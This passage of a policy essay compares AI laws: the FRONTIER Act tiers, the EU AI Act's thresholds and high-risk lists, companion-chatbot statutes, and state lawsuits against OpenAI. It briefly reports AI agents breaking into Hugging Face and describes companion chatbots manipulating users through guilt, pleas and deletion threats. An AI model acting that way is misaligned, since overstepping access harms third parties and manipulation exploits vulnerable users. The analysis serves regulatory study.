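The state laws use revenue as their financial measure, so a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue is not a "large frontier developer", however powerful its models. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which House members released in June 2026, also used revenue, with a $500 million threshold, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

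The FRONTIER Act, a later federal bill, is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with spending and revenue measured over three years.

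| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Also at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

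The bill still uses compute to decide which companies it covers, but it also uses spending to decide how much each must do. This does not fully solve the problem of the rich laboratory without revenue, which would stay in the lowest tier. However, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending any frontier developer's work, including such a laboratory's, on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws contains this power.

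Officials could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds without a new law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. They could therefore exempt ordinary models as training runs grow, but could not extend the rules to smaller models that had become dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. The act would preserve state laws that protect minors and rules about how people use AI, so most of the companion laws would probably survive. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act faces the same January deadline as the GUARD Act.

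## The EU AI Act, which uses both approaches

The European Union regulates AI by both role and capability in a single law, the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), whereas California and New York have separate laws for companions and frontier models. The Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, and general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, by how powerful they are. ChatGPT is a system built on a GPT model, so OpenAI has duties of both kinds. A start-up that rents the model for a companion app normally has only the duties for systems.

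### The high-risk list and the product route

Among the AI systems that companies may lawfully sell, "high-risk" ones are subject to the heaviest duties. The companies that put them on the market, called providers, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are specific enough that software intended for ranking job applicants is on the list but software for writing job descriptions is not. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people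 is always high-risk.

Annex I lists EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. As in EU device law, the provider writes most of this evidence.

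### Why legislators added rules for models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI only by use. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that the proposal did not include general-purpose models, and that the rapid spread of generative AI brought them into the negotiations. The underlying problem, according to CEE Legal Matters, is that intended purpose, a concept from product safety law, "doesn't sit quite right" with a system like ChatGPT that has no specific purpose.

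In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. A provider could have avoided these rules by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of foundation models, whatever people used the models for. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn and wanted companies to regulate their own models through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 placed fairly light duties on providers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of the most powerful ones.

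### The 10^25 threshold

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

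The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The table applies it to the compute estimates from the previous section.

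| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | General-purpose model in the EU (10^23) | Systemic risk presumed in the EU (10^25) | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU also counts some compute that the state laws apparently do not. One of the Act's recitals includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so some of the compute used in distilling a model counts towards the student model's total, though the compute used to train the teacher model apparently does not.

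A model that meets the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users. The power to designate models partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because the Commission could designate a small model with unusual abilities.

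A modest model behind a hugely popular companion app fits the Act's systemic-risk category poorly, even if it makes many people emotionally dependent. The number of end users is one of the criteria, but the model's capabilities or impact would have to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models.

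The Commission can raise or lower the threshold itself without a new law, which officials in California cannot do.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Legislators said they did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

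| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to AI | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
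| High-risk systems on the Annex III list | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A chatbot may not stay exempt for long, since its operator will probably want to replace the underlying model within a year or two.

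### The virtual boyfriend under the AI Act

Companionship is not on the Annex III list, so its role does not make the virtual boyfriend high-risk, however dependent its users become. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, although the AI Act and the laws on online platforms and data protection may apply to them.

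The company must tell users that the boyfriend is AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. It must do this by the first interaction and need not repeat it, whereas New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours.

The ban on harmful manipulation is potentially much stronger, with fines for a large company of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the distortion was intended. But the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

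A regulator would have a good case if an AI boyfriend told a user that it would be deleted unless she spent €2,000 on virtual gifts, and she borrowed the money. If she instead slowly stopped seeing her friends over a year of affectionate conversation, the harm might be worse, but it would be much harder to identify the decision that the company distorted.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices discuss human-like chatbots that foster unhealthy attachment in children, so the ban offers some protection to minors. Loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability, so a lonely adult probably would not qualify, though a severely depressed one might through disability. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, refers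 to the Act's "feeble safeguards", which seems a fair description of its protection for adults.

**Emotion recognition.** The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and Annex III lists these systems as high-risk. An AI boyfriend that only reads typed messages is outside the definition, even if it detects every change in the user's mood. If the company adds a feature that measures sadness in the user's voice, the app becomes high-risk from December 2027, unless an exception applies. The company must also tell users about the feature. If it instead used a model that processes speech directly and replies gently when someone sounds upset, it could argue that the system's purpose is conversation, not emotion recognition, although the user's experience would be much the same.

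The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could therefore break the law by giving pupils a companion app with the voice feature, even though the same app would be legal at home.

### A therapy app and its label

Therapy is not on the Annex III list either. A therapy app usually becomes high-risk through the MDR. If its maker says it treats depression, Rule 11 will normally require a notified body to assess it, which makes the app high-risk under the AI Act too from August 2028. The maker can show compliance with both laws in one assessment.

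A maker that successfully presents the app as a wellness product avoids both sets of duties, so the AI Act gives makers more reason to seek a wellness label than device law alone did. The bans and the disclosure duty still apply, but nobody has to check before launch whether the app recognises when a user is suicidal.

The Omnibus may reduce this difference. It lets the Commission limit particular high-risk requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, and requires the Commission to specify these cases by August 2, 2027. It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. It did not move medical devices, but the Commission's December 2025 proposal to amend the MDR would.

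### Article 25 and changes of purpose

A general assistant can become high-risk when another company gives it a new purpose. Under Article 25, whoever makes that change becomes the system's provider. If a recruitment agency adapts a general assistant and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the agency takes on the provider's duties.

The rule applies only to purposes that the Act treats as high-risk. A company that turned the assistant into a treatment for depression would normally become the provider of a high-risk system, but one that turned it into a virtual boyfriend would not, because the Act does not treat companionship as a high-risk purpose.

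The original provider is no longer responsible for the agency's version, but it must help the agency. The Omnibus specifies that it must provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms can be enough, and the agency then still has all the duties but less of the information it needs to fulfil them. An agency that builds on a model instead of adapting a finished assistant is better placed, because Article 25 separately requires a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access.

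For models, the Commission uses compute to decide when responsibility moves. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, that would be about:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A companion start-up is unlikely to spend that much on giving a chatbot a personality. It could change everything that matters to users and still be only the provider of a system under the Act.

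Who trained the model also affects who enforces the rules. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include medical devices. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT. National authorities would generally supervise a start-up's companion app built on an OpenAI model, even if it had the same conversations with users as ChatGPT.

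### Excluding high-risk uses in the terms

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026, would make it harder for a developer to keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently restrict high-risk uses or rule them out, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

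An exclusion must also match what the provider says elsewhere. Suppose the terms of a general assistant forbid ranking job applicants, but its website shows a recruiter sorting CVs with it. Under the draft, the exclusion would not count. It probably would if the website, examples and documentation all repeated it, even if some recruiters ignored it.

This reading brings intended purpose close to an ability test, because a capable system becomes high-risk unless its provider clearly rules the use out. It can be challenged because the AI Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose, and because in *Brain Products* the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat a device as medical when its maker had not intended a medical use. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

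The draft would do little about companions or therapy. Companionship cannot become a high-risk use just because OpenAI's terms don't mention it. The draft's presumption would probably not settle whether ChatGPT is a medical device, because that depends on the MDR's own definition of intended purpose.

According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. There was no public sign of it by early December.

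Legislators chose a different test for the bans that took effect on December 2. A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A general image generator can therefore break the law even if its terms prohibit such images, unless its provider took adequate precautions. A similar rule for emotional manipulation would cover both ChatGPT and the virtual boyfriend, without requiring anyone to decide which of them is a companion. It would be harder to apply, though, because a regulator can recognise a banned image much more easily than an unhealthy attachment.

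### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Act's rules for powerful models address manipulation, but on a different scale. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such codes general legal force, but developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

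Developers who follow the Code must always assess their models with systemic risk for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It focuses particularly on long conversations and on influence that people cannot easily detect. None of the three American frontier laws includes manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk.

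The Code would clearly apply to a model that could change the votes of a million people through personal conversations, but not to an AI boyfriend that persuades one user to keep paying for a subscription. A model that makes many users slightly more dependent falls between these cases. Its effect may not be "strategic", but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, and widespread dependence could be one.

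Even then, the duty belongs to the model's developer, who could train the model not to use guilt to keep people talking. That would improve every app built on it. But the developer would have no such duty if the model were below the threshold and the Commission had not designated it, even though a small model can be a convincing virtual boyfriend.

### Proposals to add companions

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. Companionship does not fit any of them, so adding it would probably require a new law. In a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament (2025) called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with an exception for those aged 13 to 15 who have parental consent.

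On September 17, 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would create the EU's first specific rules for companions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains the main duties in Article 14:

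- Providers must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

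The rules would apply to "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh criticises the boundary between these categories as hard to predict, but notes that it matters little legally because the duties are the same. This is a sensible way to deal with general assistants, because a company would gain nothing by relabelling its virtual boyfriend as a general chatbot, and OpenAI could not avoid the duties by showing that ChatGPT is not a companion. The definitions would still matter for products that might be neither, such as a homework tutor.

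The safety exception for memory would let a chatbot use what a child said yesterday about a peanut allergy or suicidal thoughts. It is less clear that the exception would let a tutoring chatbot remember a student's dyslexia, so someone would presumably need to change the default setting.

The emotional dependency standard is harder to apply. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message is clearly harmful, but weeks of them might lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. A provider has to judge this risk before launch, when it has no long-term users to study. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training, although training can produce the agreeable manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

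The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, is mainly a consumer law and would protect adults too. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would apply regardless of the business model, so nobody would have to decide whether an app was a companion. If the virtual boyfriend begged users to stay whenever they opened the cancellation page, a regulator could treat that as manipulative design without proving the significant harm that the AI Act requires. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

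It is less clear how well consumer law would deal with affection that is not directly tied to a purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas, including rules on addictive design, but leave open whether it would protect people well enough from AI agents.

Both acts were still proposals in late November, when Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reported on the Commission's plans. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on each text before it becomes law. The Digital Fairness Act would then apply 12 months after entering into force.

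## Six products tested against each definition

The laws are easier to compare when the same products go through all of them:

- **AI therapy app.** A start-up sells it as a treatment for depression. It runs on a rented frontier model, remembers earlier sessions and asks users how they have been feeling.
- **Wellness coach.** This is the same software after the start-up has replaced "treats depression" with "helps you relax" in its advertising, instructions and app store listing.
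- **Romantic companion.** This is the virtual boyfriend in its original form, with his memory and his unprompted questions.
- **General assistant.** It works like ChatGPT and has a memory. Its developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- **Homework tutor.** A company builds it on a licensed frontier model and sells it to families. It remembers what each student finds hard and encourages them.
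- **Mia.** Someone downloads the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a free chat program, then writes a page describing a girlfriend called Mia. At four bits per parameter the model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it runs on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection.

In the table, "covered" means that the law imposes duties on whoever offers the product to users. The table treats laws that have passed but not yet taken effect as in force. For the EU AI Act, it counts only the heavy duties for high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, because the lighter duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI applies to almost any chatbot on sale in the EU.

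| Product | FDA (intended use) | Illinois (therapy) | New York 2025 (features) | New York 2026 (technology) | California SB 243 (ability) | Colorado (public chatbot) | SB 53 (compute) | EU AI Act (use or compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI therapy app | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Wellness coach | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
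| Romantic companion | Not covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General assistant | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Homework tutor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed |
| Mia | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |

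### The disputed cells

**FDA.** The start-up changed its claims about the wellness coach but not the product's design, which the FDA can also use as evidence of intent. In practice, though, the agency would probably leave the start-up alone. The general assistant's status is disputed for the same reason as ChatGPT Health's, since its maker disclaims medical use but knows that people ask it for diagnoses.

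**Illinois.** These cells depend on how broadly a court reads the word "improve". The case for coverage is strongest for the wellness coach, because it still delivers a course of therapy without a licensed professional. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, which would exclude the general assistant and the virtual boyfriend.

**New York 2025.** The therapy app and the wellness coach have all three listed features, but they meet the definition only if the start-up also designed them to simulate a human-like relationship. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) does not limit this to romance, friendship or companionship, so a therapist-patient relationship could count. The start-up could reply that it simulates a treatment, but that is hard to argue if the app asks about the user's mother by name. The general assistant probably falls outside the definition, because its developer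 designed it as a tool for any task.

**California.** SB 243 probably covers the general assistant, for the reasons given earlier. The tutor is a closer case, because its maker could cite the exemption for "productivity and analysis related to source information", which arguably includes explaining a textbook chapter. But the exemption applies only to bots used for nothing else, and students talk to tutors about other things. The law's purpose doesn't settle whether the tutor is covered either. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, the sponsors wanted to protect minors from the effects of ongoing social communication with AI companions. A tutor is not a companion in the usual sense, but it talks to minors for months.

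In Colorado, an algebra tutor might qualify for the narrow-topic exemption, but one that helps with every school subject probably would not. The state also appears to exempt some school tools, but that exemption may not help a company that sells to families.

Mia's status in Colorado is uncertain because the act doesn't apply only to companies that offer a chatbot to consumers. The Colorado General Assembly's summary also mentions anyone who "develops and makes publicly available" a conversational service. Meta trained a version of Llama to hold conversations and put it on the internet for anyone to download. Meta could answer that it published a model file, which is not a service because it does nothing until someone runs it, and that seems the better argument.

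Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists systems intended to "evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer what a student learns next. The tutor marks answers and chooses the next exercise, so it fits those words. However, the entry seems to be about schools and other institutions, and this company sells to families. If it began selling to schools, it would have a much weaker case that the entry doesn't cover its tutor.

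### How a product leaves a category

A new label helps the start-up in three of the eight columns and makes no difference in the other five. The app goes from covered to disputed under the FDA's rules and in Illinois. It escapes the EU's heavy duties because EU device law relies on the maker's own materials. Relabelling is a risky defence in Illinois, where Slingshot withdrew Ash instead.

On a literal reading, the therapy app, the wellness coach and the virtual boyfriend would all fall outside the definition in New York's 2025 law if they stopped asking unprompted questions about feelings. New York's 2026 law bans such questions for minors, so the same change is a step towards complying with it.

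The ability test in SB 243 is much harder to avoid, but it also covers the general assistant and perhaps the tutor. New York's 2026 law and Colorado's cover general assistants because their definitions describe the technology, with little or no reference to companionship. The Business Council objected that the definition in an earlier New York draft covered many tools that did not "pose the companion-chatbot harms" behind the bill, but legislators kept that part of the definition.

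SB 53 applies regardless of a product's role. Of the six products, it covers only the general assistant, although the virtual boyfriend and the tutor could run on the same model. The EU AI Act depends partly on role, since it combines a compute threshold with a list of uses.

### Why almost every law misses Mia

Mia could pass the ability test in SB 243 as easily as the virtual boyfriend. The laws don't cover her because they put their duties on an operator, and she has none. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), for example, defines the operator as whoever "provides a covered AI companion to a user". Meta supplies only the model, the chat program's developer supplies only the interface, and the user writes the character, so none of them clearly provides a companion to anyone else.

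That would change if somebody bundled the pieces. A website that offered Mia as a single download would arguably be an operator, even though she runs offline. So would a company that sold her as a phone app with the model stored on the phone. Such an operator could include a crisis message in the download, but it couldn't know whether the message appeared, and users could delete it.

In the EU, Meta has some duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, but they would not change anything that Mia says.

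Legislators can reasonably leave most of this gap open. Setting up Mia takes more effort than installing an app, and preventing it would mean restricting the publication of small models that people use for many other purposes. But the gap will matter more if strict rules push devoted users off commercial apps, because people who lose an AI partner that way have a good reason to learn to run one at home.

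### Duties that depend on the conversation

Even if only a broad definition resists evasion, legislators can limit the burden on harmless products through their choice of duties, for example by imposing a duty that arises only when a user says something that calls for it. New York's 2025 law does this. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, requires a protocol with "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and to refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line.

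This duty would require very little of the homework tutor. It would apply only when a student writes that they want to die, and that student needs a crisis line number as much as a user of a companion app does. So there is little reason to limit the duty to companions, as New York's 2025 law does. By contrast, Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) describes Colorado's protocol as part of a baseline for conversational AI services.

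A trigger of this kind works best when the response is mild, because detection produces many false alarms. Take one million weekly users and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9 = 1,350 correct flags

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

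Only about 12% of the flagged users would be in danger. If danger were a tenth as common among the tutor's students, about 1.3% of the students flagged would be in danger. An unnecessary message about a crisis line does little harm, so this many false alarms is acceptable under a duty like New York's. It would be much less acceptable under a duty to call the user's mother, which China's rules can require when a life is clearly in danger. A provider with that duty needs a far more accurate detector or a person who checks each case.

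Conversation triggers have two other limits. They require the operator's software to scan everything users write, including the most private parts, and they work poorly for emotional dependence, which usually produces no single message that could trigger a response. Reminders and limits on memory or time address dependence better, but they apply to everyone, including people who only want help with chemistry.

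### Duties that grow with risk or size

California's "reasonable measures" standard lets a low-risk tutor do less than a companion app, but it leaves some uncertainty about how much is enough. Thresholds based on users or revenue are more certain but are a poor guide to the risk each user faces. SB 1119, for example, exempts smaller operators from its independent audits until 2032, regardless of how attached their users are.

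This is defensible if the threshold only adds duties. A small company may be unable to afford an audit, but it can afford to show a crisis message. China uses its thresholds this way, while those in the Utah and Nebraska bills would have decided whether the law applied at all. Gluck and Fryc note that coverage under those bills also depends on whether minors are likely to use the chatbot, which is a better guide to risk but would cover most homework tutors.

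Gluck told the Associated Press that the different approaches of California and New York could both serve as models for other states when legislatures return in 2027 (Levy).

### Exemptions for bots that cannot leave their topic

New York's 2026 law exempts some bots only if they cannot leave their topic. A company can't meet this condition by relabeling the bot; it has to limit what the bot can discuss, which also makes the bot safer. If legislators extended the exemption to education, a tutoring bot that refused to discuss anything except schoolwork could keep remembering that a student has dyslexia.

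The word "unable" is too strict, however. If students made 50,000 off-topic requests in a year and the tutor refused 99.9% of them, it would still answer 50. The condition could also penalise a bot for giving a suicidal user a crisis line number, as could Colorado's draft rule on menu-based bots. A better version would require reliable refusals in realistic tests and allow a fixed crisis message.

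Some useful products can't meet any version of the condition. A language tutor has to talk about food, holidays and the student's family, because that is how people practise a language.

### Lawsuits that need no category

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They relied mainly on their states' consumer protection laws, which apply to misleading claims about products of any kind. The courts don't have to decide in these cases whether ChatGPT is a companion, a therapist or a medical device.

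The states filed eight separate suits, but the suits share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app, and safeguards that users can easily get around. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also treat its flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

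Other claims are less about conversation. Several states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents, following the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal claim about conduct that endangers a community (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

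The attorneys general want civil penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. Some of the suits would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

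The timing of the allegations may help OpenAI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) observed that they may all predate August, when the company introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current product is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended. Later improvements could weaken the case for a court order, but they would not change whether OpenAI's earlier safety claims were true.

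By early December there were no public reports of a ruling in any of the eight cases, which are part of a larger group that includes state lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and asked for a temporary injunction on September 28 (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). Texas has also sued both (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

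### What the suits can replace

Existing law lets a state act before its legislature has agreed on a definition. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of more than 150 bills had not had a committee vote. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states that "No law has an AI exemption". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an earlier suit in Kentucky as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes.

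Relabelling is also a poor defence against this kind of suit. If the start-up calls its therapy app a wellness coach that is "safe for everyone", the app may fall outside device law, but the start-up has made a new claim that a state can test.

A company that promises less is harder to sue for deception. The maker of the virtual boyfriend could warn users plainly that it is software and that some people become dependent on it. A state would then have to argue that the product is unfair or a public nuisance, which is less straightforward than proving a statement false. Nobody advertised Mia, so a deception claim could not rest on advertising.

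Lawsuits also generally follow an injury, and they don't give other companies advance rules for checking ages or responding when a user mentions suicide. A judge can order such measures after a trial or approve them in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children and an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which shows how much lawsuits can achieve. But the protections bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

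The request about self-improving models shows that scope creep can happen without a statutory category. A case about what OpenAI told parents could end with a judge deciding which AI research the company is allowed to do. Legislators can hear from researchers and other companies before they make such a rule, and can have a specialised agency apply it, while a state court relies on the evidence that the two sides choose to present.

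Attorneys general will choose large defendants, because a suit against OpenAI affects more people and can recover more money. A statute that requires a crisis protocol applies to a companion app with 5,000 users on the day it launches, when no attorney general is likely to have heard of it.
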